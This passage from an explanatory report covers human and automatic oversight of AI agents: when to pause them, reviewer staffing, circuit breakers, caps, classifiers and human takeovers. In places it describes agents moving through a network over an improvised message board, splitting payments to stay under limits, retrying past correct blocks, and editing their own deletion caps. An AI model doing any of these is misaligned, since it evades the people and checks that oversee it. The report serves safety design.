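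The rest of the fleet, however, should keep working until a reviewer confirms that the alert is true. Pausing all 1,000 agents for ten minutes would cost $2,000. Suppose that a fault they all shared would do $1 million of harm in that time, and that one true alert in ten comes from a shared fault. Before review, the probability of a shared fault is about 0.09%, so the expected harm is about $900, less than the cost of the pause. Once a reviewer confirms the alert, the probability rises to 10% and the expected harm to $100,000, so the company should pause all the agents.

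These prices are invented, and a real company would have to guess at its own, but the guesses can be rough. The first decision is the same whether 1% or 0.1% of alerts are true, because both are far above one in 25,000.

If harm and the cost of pausing both build up steadily, the company can compare them per minute, regardless of how long the pause lasts. Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute. A 1% chance of a fault like that would have justified a pause costing up to $100,000 a minute.

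Pausing can be more dangerous than continuing, as it would be for a hospital ventilator or a car in the fast lane of a motorway. PagerDuty's incident commanders continue by default for a similar reason. They propose a plan, ask whether anyone strongly objects, and go ahead if nobody does, because waiting for everyone to agree would prolong an incident that is already doing damage. PagerDuty tells commanders that a wrong decision is better than no decision, which is reasonable advice if they can reverse the step they choose.

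AI companies are beginning to set their own deadlines. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

### How many reviewers a company needs

Every paused agent waits for a reviewer, so the company needs enough reviewers to keep the pauses short. Its monitor raises about 1,009 alerts a day, or 42 an hour. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can handle 12 an hour. Three reviewers would fall behind by six alerts an hour, so at least four must be on duty.

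Four are enough on average, but alerts arrive irregularly and sometimes bunch together. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang solved the same problem for telephone exchanges in 1917. In his formula, now known as Erlang C, λ is the number of alerts per hour, μ the number one reviewer can handle per hour, *c* the number of reviewers, and *a* the workload, λ/μ. The probability that an alert has to wait is:

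**P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)**

The mean wait, counting alerts that don't wait at all, is:

**mean wait = P / (cμ − λ)**

For the software company, *a* is 42/12, or 3.5. With four reviewers, *B* is about 50 and the other terms add up to about 17.8, so *P* is 50/67.8, or 74%. The mean wait is 0.74/(48 − 42) hours, which is about 7 minutes.

| Alerts per hour | Reviewers | Alerts that have to wait | Mean wait |
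|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (normal day) | 4 | 74% | 7.4 minutes |
| 42 | 5 | 38% | 1.3 minutes |
| 42 | 6 | 18% | 21 seconds |
| 126 (incident) | 6 | Nearly all | Grows without limit |
| 126 | 11 | 83% | 8.3 minutes |
| 126 | 14 | 23% | 20 seconds |

Six reviewers on duty would keep the queue short because they would be busy only 58% of the time. A manager might prefer four, who would be busy 88% of the time, but about one alert in six would then wait more than 15 minutes. Keeping six people on duty day and night is expensive because it takes about 25 full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

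Passing an alert to a person also delays the alerts behind it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI tasks that go to human experts, counts this delay as a cost alongside the expert's labour, and allows it to rise more steeply as the queue gets longer. A company therefore needs to know how many reviewers it has before it chooses an alert threshold. Lowering the threshold after a confirmed fault would otherwise make sense, but it could produce more alerts than the reviewers can handle.

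### When an incident triples the alerts

Suppose a bad update triples the alerts to 126 an hour. Six reviewers can handle 72, so the queue grows by 54 an hour. After one hour a new alert waits 45 minutes, and after two hours it waits 90. The same staffing gives a 21-second wait on a normal day, but it fails in the emergency, when more of the alerts are likely to be true. The real result could be worse, because the calculation assumes that reviewers under pressure work as quickly and carefully as usual.

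The company could call in eight more reviewers, for a total of 14, and the mean wait would eventually return to about 20 seconds. But if they took half an hour to arrive, 27 alerts would already be waiting, and the team would need almost 40 more minutes to clear them. Calling in extra staff helps in an incident that lasts for hours, provided they already know the system.

Grouping related alerts works faster. Google aims for close to one alert per incident. If the bad update caused all 84 extra alerts an hour, grouping would have to remove more than 54 of them for the six reviewers to keep up.

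The software could also pause agents automatically when the queue gets too long. Besanson argues that escalation no longer works once the expected wait is longer than the time people have to undo the action, and that the system should then refuse the action. Six reviewers could clear 12 alerts in ten minutes, so if the software company needed an answer within that time, the rule could take effect when 12 alerts were waiting. In this incident, that would happen after about 13 minutes. Paused agents also stop producing alerts, which helps the reviewers catch up.

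A burst of false alerts could trigger an automatic pause that stops the whole company, and an attacker might cause such a burst on purpose. The pause would do less damage if it first stopped only irreversible actions and agents that already had an alert against them. An automatic pause is still the best first response because it can take effect before anyone arrives or knows the cause, and it gives people time to group the alerts and call for help.

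### Why people hesitate to stop a system

Giving people the right to stop a system helps little if they are afraid to use it. A well-known example comes from Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving at first, but it stops if the leader hasn't cleared the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station, a deadline every worker can see.

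The Economist reported in 2006 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs about twice a week. The magazine attributed Ford's low number to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The plants may have had different numbers of defects or counted differently, but Ford's workers probably saw more than two problems a week worth reporting.

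People may fear blame for stopping work even when the rules encourage it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to halt unsafe work. The rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the disaster, cites a survey from a few weeks earlier in which 46% of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey does not show that fear kept anyone silent on the night of the explosion, and the crew also misread an important pressure test that night.

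Pressure to keep to a schedule can shift the burden of proof from showing that an action is safe to showing that it is unsafe, without anyone announcing the change. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's management withdrew the advice. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, later told the official inquiry that the company had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when it normally had to prove a launch was safe. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

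Staff may also be unsure whether a problem is serious enough, or whether the decision is theirs. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that on-call staff at OpenAI traced an alert on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since promised to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return. PagerDuty has also seen responders stay as cautious during an incident as they are in everyday work, and so delay a risky repair that the situation calls for.

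Written authority to stop a system reduces uncertainty, but it doesn't remove the fear of being wrong. The Navy dealt with that fear on its carriers by not punishing sailors who suspended flying unnecessarily. After serious incidents, Google's engineers write reviews that concentrate on events and don't blame individuals. A company can check whether such policies work by planting a convincing fault in a drill and seeing whether anyone stops the system. It should also expect many unnecessary stops. At the software company, more than 99 of every 100 justified pauses would turn out to be unnecessary, so a manager who criticised each one would discourage staff from pausing the agents.

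## Automatic limits and circuit breakers

The rule that pauses the software company's agents when 12 alerts are waiting is an automatic limit, because a machine enforces it without a human decision. A circuit breaker is an automatic limit that pauses activity for a time once a threshold is crossed. For any automatic limit, people therefore have to decide beforehand what the machine measures, what value triggers the limit, what the machine then does, how long the effect lasts and how normal operation resumes.

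Suppose the company wants to stop its agents from deleting too many customer records. It could count each agent's deletions, block further ones after 20 in an hour, and lift the block when the hour ends. Any of these choices can be wrong. An agent that overwrites records with blanks never adds to the count, and a faulty agent can delete another 20 records every hour until somebody notices. Requiring an engineer to lift the block would stop the repeated deletions, but legitimate work would also have to wait for the engineer.

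Dai and colleagues propose that a company give an AI system more autonomy only after tying each safety requirement to a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person to escalate to. They also point out that a prompt can't enforce a limit. An agent told to make no more than 20 deletions can still make a 21st, so the software that carries out deletions should enforce the limit.

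### Checking orders before they reach the market

Stock markets have used automatic limits for decades. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule for brokers who send orders directly to an exchange. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires the broker's systems to reject any order that would take a customer or the firm itself past a credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders of implausible price or size. The credit and capital limits matter because they cap the total, and a faulty program can send thousands of orders that each look reasonable, as Knight Capital's did.

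The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks, so a customer can't loosen them. The broker must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists firms' failure to set reasonable order limits and capital thresholds among its findings in *Market Access Rule*.

The EU's version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, is more specific. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. A firm must count every order as soon as it sends it, because orders that haven't yet become completed trades could otherwise carry it past the limit. A separate counter tracks how often a trading strategy has repeated, and after a set number of repetitions the system switches off until a designated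 employee switches it back on.

Sometimes a firm has a good reason to send an order that its own controls have blocked. RTS 6 allows this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it. Without such a procedure, traders might raise the limit for all orders and forget to lower it.

RTS 6 also requires real-time alerts within five seconds of an event and a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. At its average rate of loss, Knight Capital would have lost about $850,000 in five seconds, before anyone had started responding to the alert. A kill function can't reverse completed trades, which caused Knight's losses. Alerts and kill functions are useful after the order checks have failed, but they can't replace those checks.

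### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Order checks protect a firm from its own program. Exchanges also need limits for when many programs, each working as designed, drive prices down together. This happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

The most heavily traded contract that day was the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. It traded on an exchange run by CME Group, whose chairman described the fall in its price to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). Many traders had placed stop orders, which become sell orders once the price falls to a chosen level. At 1:45 p.m. Chicago time, heavy selling pushed the price from just under 1,070 to 1,062. A stop order for 150 contracts then took it to 1,060.25, which triggered more stop orders, and another 150 contracts took it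 to 1,056, a price that would have triggered still more.

CME's software stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds whenever stop orders were about to move the E-mini by more than 6 points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

Duffy had an interest in praising CME's software, but the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues, a group of outside experts that advised the two US market regulators, also concluded that the pause had worked. Its *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) credited the pause with giving buyers a chance to enter orders. This is plausible, since the last part of the fall took about half a second and falling prices were triggering more selling. Nobody can know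 whether the price would have recovered without the pause. The committee also doubted that five seconds would be enough if bad news had caused the fall, because only computers can respond that quickly.

Individual shares had no such pause, and some kept falling after the E-mini recovered. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of them, but brokers' systems sent the orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded for one cent. Duffy blamed the inconsistent rules, which fits Accenture's case but not 3M's. By the times in Duffy's testimony, 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it.

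Trading firms' own safety systems may have made matters worse. Many high-speed trading programs shut themselves down when prices moved too far or data arrived late, and stayed off until senior staff reset them. Each shutdown was prudent for the firm, but together they removed buyers from the market when sellers most needed them. A limit that protects one system can therefore harm other systems that depend on that system.

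#### What the exchanges changed

The market-wide halts did not trigger on 6 May because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. in New York only a 20% fall would have stopped trading. Regulators and exchanges added limits on single shares and later lowered the market-wide thresholds.

| Limit | Trigger | Action | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini pause, 2010 | Stop orders would move the price more than 6 points | No trades for 5 seconds, but traders can enter orders | Automatic; the pause can repeat with wider limits |
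| Single-share pause, from June 2010 | Price moves 10% within 5 minutes | All markets stop trading the share for at least 5 minutes | An auction on the share's main exchange |
| Price bands, which later replaced the single-share pause | Price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average | No trades outside the band | At once if buyers or sellers return; otherwise a pause |
| Current market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Share trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the day at 20% | Exchanges reopen the market |

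The advisory committee recommended price bands because the single-share pause had two weaknesses. One mistaken trade could trigger it and stop everyone from trading the share for five minutes, even if buyers were ready to trade at the normal price. The pause also didn't prevent the mistaken trade. A price band blocks that trade and lets trading at sensible prices continue.

Exchanges now link some of their limits to prevent trading from moving elsewhere. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* explains that its share-index futures halt when the stock market does, though their halt lasts 10 minutes. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a newer rule under which a sudden move in a leading share-index future pauses the whole group of related futures and their options. The rule also applies when prices rise. Interactive Brokers records several such pauses on 9 April 2025,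 after an announcement that the US would delay new tariffs.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trader who expects a trading halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If enough traders do this, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a trading halt. As prices in the model approached the threshold that triggers a halt, they swung more sharply and trading increased, which made a halt more likely. Market data supported these predictions. The overall effect on investors depended on why they traded. Halts did more harm when investors traded to share risks, and more good when they speculated on mistaken beliefs.

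In the best-known example, China introduced rules in January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the scheme. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices and contributed to volatility. The thresholds were so close together that, after the first halt, traders had good reason to fear the market would close for the day.

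The American halts of March 2020 went better. As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, setting off the first market-wide halts since 1997. An industry group that reviewed them in 2021 concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm, although the exchanges that operate the halts took part in the review. On the first three days the index closed down more than 7%. The halts gave investors 15 minutes to absorb real news, and weren't meant to stop prices from falling further in response to it.

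Price limits on single shares can also produce the magnet effect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that reached their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling increased six-fold when the market index came within 3% of a general halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering halts based on how sharply prices are moving instead of at a fixed price. This reduced the effect in its mathematical model.

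Software agents could produce something similar if they know about a limit and can plan around it. An agent allowed 20 deletions an hour might rush to use all 20 before the hour ends, and one with a payment limit might split a large payment into several smaller ones that fall below it. A company can check whether its agents' actions cluster just under a limit.

### Avoiding collisions in the air

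Airliners carry a system called TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It measures closeness mainly in time:

**time to closest approach ≈ distance / closing speed**

Two jets flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. At high altitude, TCAS warns the crews when about 48 seconds remain, which is 12 nautical miles at that speed. If the aircraft are still on course to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, at just under 9 miles, it orders a manoeuvre. TCAS uses time because a fixed distance would give fast aircraft too little warning or raise constant false alarms for slow ones. But when one aircraft is slowly catching up with another, they can come very close while the calculated time is still long, so TCAS also uses a minimum distance.

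The systems on the two aircraft exchange radio messages so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. The decision is automatic, but the pilots normally carry it out, and the designers assumed they would begin within about five seconds.

#### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, issued commands for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction, while the DHL crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided,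 killing all 71 people on board.

Either set of orders alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed the TCAS orders, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude, so if the DHL jet had stayed level, the Russian airliner would have passed beneath it. The controller didn't know TCAS had issued any orders, because the system did not send them to the ground.

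Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that international rules, national rules and operating manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do in such a conflict. The Russian airline's manual gave priority to the controller. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite, and require controllers to stop giving instructions once a pilot reports a TCAS order. A company with both automatic limits and human responders needs a similar rule. Everyone should know in advance whether an engineer may restart agents that a limit has just paused, and how the engineer would learn of the pause.

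#### Pulling up without the pilot

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014, acts without waiting for the pilot. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a digital map of the ground. It takes control only when the escape path is about to touch a safety margin above the terrain, and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

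Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so they would switch off a ground-collision avoidance system that disrupted their training by pulling up too early. The system's designers therefore ranked their aims: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then avoid collisions. The system acts later than an alert pilot would, so when it activates, the pilot is nearly always confused, distracted or unconscious. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn and dived towards the ground. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive while the instructor was still shouting "recover" over the radio.

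By July 2019 the US military credited the system with saving eight F-16 pilots in seven incidents, and later counts are higher. These counts depend on judgments about what would have happened otherwise, but the judgments are easy to believe when an unconscious pilot is heading for the ground. The system can work so well because the ground stays still, the aircraft's movements are predictable and the same manoeuvre solves nearly every case.

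### A simple controller in reserve

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a general design for this kind of protection, called the simplex architecture or, more broadly, runtime assurance. A complex controller, which might be an AI model, normally runs the system. A simple, thoroughly checked controller stands by, and a small program switches control between them. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls had a backup based on those of the older 747.

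The switch can't wait until the system is already unsafe, because the simple controller needs time and room to recover. It has to act while recovery is still possible, even if the complex controller does the worst thing it can before the next check. For a driverless car approaching an obstacle, the complex controller may stay in charge only while:

**distance > vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)² / 2b**

Here v is the car's speed, Δ is the time between checks, a is the car's maximum acceleration and b is how hard it can brake. The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check if it accelerated as hard as possible. The last term is the distance it would then need to stop.

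A car travelling at 20 metres per second, which can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 6, must hand over to the simple controller at 36 metres if it checks every tenth of a second. If it checked only once a second, it would have to hand over at 61 metres, so frequent checks give the complex controller more freedom. The guarantee holds only if these numbers are accurate. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would have to hand over at 104 metres, so a switch set for dry roads would act far too late.

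The software company could apply the same idea to deleted records. Suppose its staff can restore 2,000 records a minute from backups, and customers can tolerate an outage of 30 minutes. The company can then recover from 60,000 deletions. If the agents could delete at most 5,000 records between checks, the switch should act at 55,000 deletions and limit the agents to read-only access, which is a simple, safe fallback.

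A leak of customer data leaves no such margin, so the switch would have to act before the agent sends anything. Many software agents' tasks also lack a simple controller that could finish the work. A car can stop at the roadside, but stopping a database migration halfway may be worse than finishing it or never starting it.

### Caps and blocked actions in AI services

Caps on how much an AI system can do or spend are among the simplest limits. A common kind of rate cap works like a bucket of permits. Suppose each of the software company's 1,000 agents can hold 20 permits to delete a record, uses one for each deletion, and gains 10 new ones an hour. The most it can delete in a given number of hours is:

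**deletions ≤ 20 + 10 × hours**

A runaway agent could therefore delete only 21 records in ten minutes, however fast it worked. But if all 1,000 agents had the same fault, they could delete 21,000. The company also needs a cap on the whole fleet, just as the SEC's rule requires a limit on a broker's total as well as on each customer.

Spending caps can fail when spending is recorded late. If runaway agents spend $300 a minute on computing and the company updates its spending total every ten minutes, the agents can exceed the cap by $3,000 before anything stops them. The remedy, as in RTS 6, is to count each commitment when the agent makes it.

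Caps don't help with a single harmful action, such as publishing a password. For that, a company can block particular commands or have another program judge each action. In a test on 10,000 real actions, Anthropic's program for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The program missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. At those rates, the software company would each day stop about eight of its ten harmful actions and wrongly block about 4,000 harmless ones.

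Those 4,000 blocks would overwhelm the company's reviewers if a person had to handle each one. Anthropic's program avoids this by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try a safer way. The program calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false block therefore causes little disruption, but an agent that keeps trying to get around a correct block also gets several more attempts.

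### Sending requests to a weaker model

A company that sells access to an AI model can also limit what the model helps people do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it worried that criminals could use the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI models, called classifiers, check requests for signs of these uses. If they flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice.

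OpenAI had used the same method with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting suspicious requests to GPT-5.2 and letting affected users regain access by verifying their identity. For some requests to the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs extra checks that delay the answer, and users can choose a faster, weaker model instead of waiting.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model disrupts users less than refusing them, so a company can set the threshold for flagging low. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it deliberately flags requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, someone who narrowly evades the classifier usually gets only a harmless answer. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked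 their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged routine programming more often.

#### How many blocks are mistaken

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks, and users in some fields encountered the safeguards far more often. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers saw the model switch on about 8% of tasks in one general index and about 35% in a test of long agent tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

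These figures also don't measure how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests, because nobody sorted the requests into harmful and harmless. One result suggests that many of the blocked requests were harmless. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions, which come from a published exam that researchers have used for years.

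Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology filter that it knew was too broad. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company blocked almost all biology requests at launch because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, and biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its tests. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the original biology blocks were probably unnecessary. The 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through before or after the change.

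Blocks are more disruptive for an agent that works unattended than for a person in a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can cause a block even when the user's request would not. After a block in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers who connect their own software to the model have to set up this fallback themselves, and if they haven't, the flagged request goes unanswered. An unattended agent could therefore stop in the middle of the night, or run until morning on a weaker model without its operator knowing.

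#### Hidden limits

One of Fable 5's limits applied to requests about developing advanced language models, and users originally got no notice when it took effect. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limit visible, though users might see more false blocks as a result.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Hiding a limit does help against attackers, but an operator who can't tell that it has acted may mistake its effects for a fault in the model, or rely on work that the limit has made worse. For systems that run unattended, a visible limit is better even if it blocks more harmless requests, because operators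 can count the blocks and report them.

### When a limit does more harm than good

Automatic limits can fail to act when they should, or act when they shouldn't, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. Critics of automatic safeguards argue that each one adds a part that can break and a behaviour that operators have to understand. Defenders reply that a limit can be far simpler than the system it protects, work independently of it, and be tested thoroughly.

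A rough calculation helps to decide between them. A limit is worth having when:

**D × (1 − q) × H > F × C**

D is how many times a year the limit is needed, q is the chance that it fails when needed, and H is the harm it would prevent each time. F is how many times a year it acts by mistake, and C is the cost of each mistake. Suppose the software company expects one runaway fault a year, which would do $1 million of damage, and the limit fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If mistakenly pausing all the agents for ten minutes costs $2,000, the limit is worthwhile with up to 495 mistaken pauses a year, or more than one a day.

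With MCAS, a mistaken action could do as much harm as the accident it was meant to prevent, so even a very low rate of mistakes was too high. The case for automatic limits is therefore stronger when the action is mild and people can reverse it, such as a five-second pause or a switch to read-only access, than when the limit steers an aircraft, shuts a hospital system down or stops a task halfway. The case for the Air Force's system is still strong even though it steers the aircraft, because it acts only when a crash is otherwise almost certain.

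A spending cap is a simple limit, but a classifier is not. Engineers can test a cap on deletions by having an agent try to exceed it using dummy records. A classifier is itself an AI model, and nobody can test it on every possible request. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general technique for defeating Fable 5's safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Wherever it can, a company should therefore back up a classifier with a cap on something countable, such as deletions or spending, so that a request or action the classifier misses can do only limited damage.

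A limit can easily lose its independence from the agent it restricts. At the software company, the agents write code, and the limits on them are also code. If an agent has permission to edit the file that contains its own deletion cap, a fault in the agent could remove the cap. The company should keep that file where no agent can change it, and have someone retry the 21st deletion after every update to check that the cap still blocks it.

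## People taking over from an automated system

If a cap stops one of the software company's agents halfway through moving a database, an engineer has to finish the move or undo it. This is a takeover, because the engineer takes control of the task instead of blocking or correcting one decision. The engineer has to notice the problem, understand the situation, choose an action and carry it out, and the takeover can fail at any of these steps.

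In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying what they had detected and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act. Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, blames a design that used the driver as a passive backup.

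In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots noticed the problem immediately but did not understand it. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and lost lift. The crew never identified the stall, despite a repeated warning, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

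### How quickly drivers resume control

Most measurements of takeovers come from driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself until a sound, light or vibration signals the driver to take over. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or looking away from the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent or if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, which a driver on an ordinary trip would not have done.

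Some drivers also take much longer than average to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over on a simulated motorway when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest driver took almost 26 seconds, long enough to travel about 800 metres at 70 miles per hour. Drivers might respond faster in an emergency, but a designer can't count on that. Under the United Nations rule for cars that keep their own lane, drivers normally have at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts stopping itself.

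A fast response may still be a poor one. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds took less time to understand the situation and choose what to do, so they acted sooner, but they checked their mirrors less and braked harder.

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first steers or brakes, but the driver may not yet have proper control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after an automated system switched off. A car maker that allows three seconds for a takeover because that is the average would be relying on drivers who cannot yet steer steadily.

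### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why takeovers are so difficult. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. The operator of an automated chemical plant therefore has little to do on a normal day, but has to step in when something unusual happens. Stepping in takes more skill than ordinary work, but the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand.

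Bainbridge argued that operators of automated systems lose manual skill and knowledge of how the process behaves. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth, then be unable to tell whether the original fault or the correction is causing the swings. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

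Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. If a tank is leaking, an automatic valve may keep the level steady by letting in more liquid, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open. Software agents can also hide a fault by retrying a failing command until it works. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to raise an alert when they were compensating for something unusual.

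Bainbridge thought that faults that do damage within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower faults, operators could gain time with a few responses they had practised until they could carry them out without thinking.

Bainbridge supported her argument with examples from industry and aviation, but did not measure how much skill operators lost. She also suspected that the first automated plants looked safer than they were, because their operators had learned the job by hand and the next generation would not have that experience.

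### How much skill people lose

Later studies of airline pilots support part of the argument. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map and recognising a failed instrument.

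Manual skill can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the difference in recent practice is the most likely explanation.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out growths that could turn into cancer during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the system, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workloads could also explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within months, while still doing the procedure regularly.

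People need frequent practice to keep a skill they rarely use. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation on a dummy at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised once a year. Resuscitation is a short physical routine, so the best interval for practising software fault diagnosis may be different. But an annual drill is probably not enough for any emergency skill that people don't use in their daily work.

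Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. In 2013 the FAA similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies as well as fixed procedures. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never get to practise on real faults.

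### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so companies employ remote assistants to advise it. At Waymo, which runs the largest such service in the United States, the car does all the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, and an available assistant from a shared pool answers it and returns to the pool, rather than watching particular cars.

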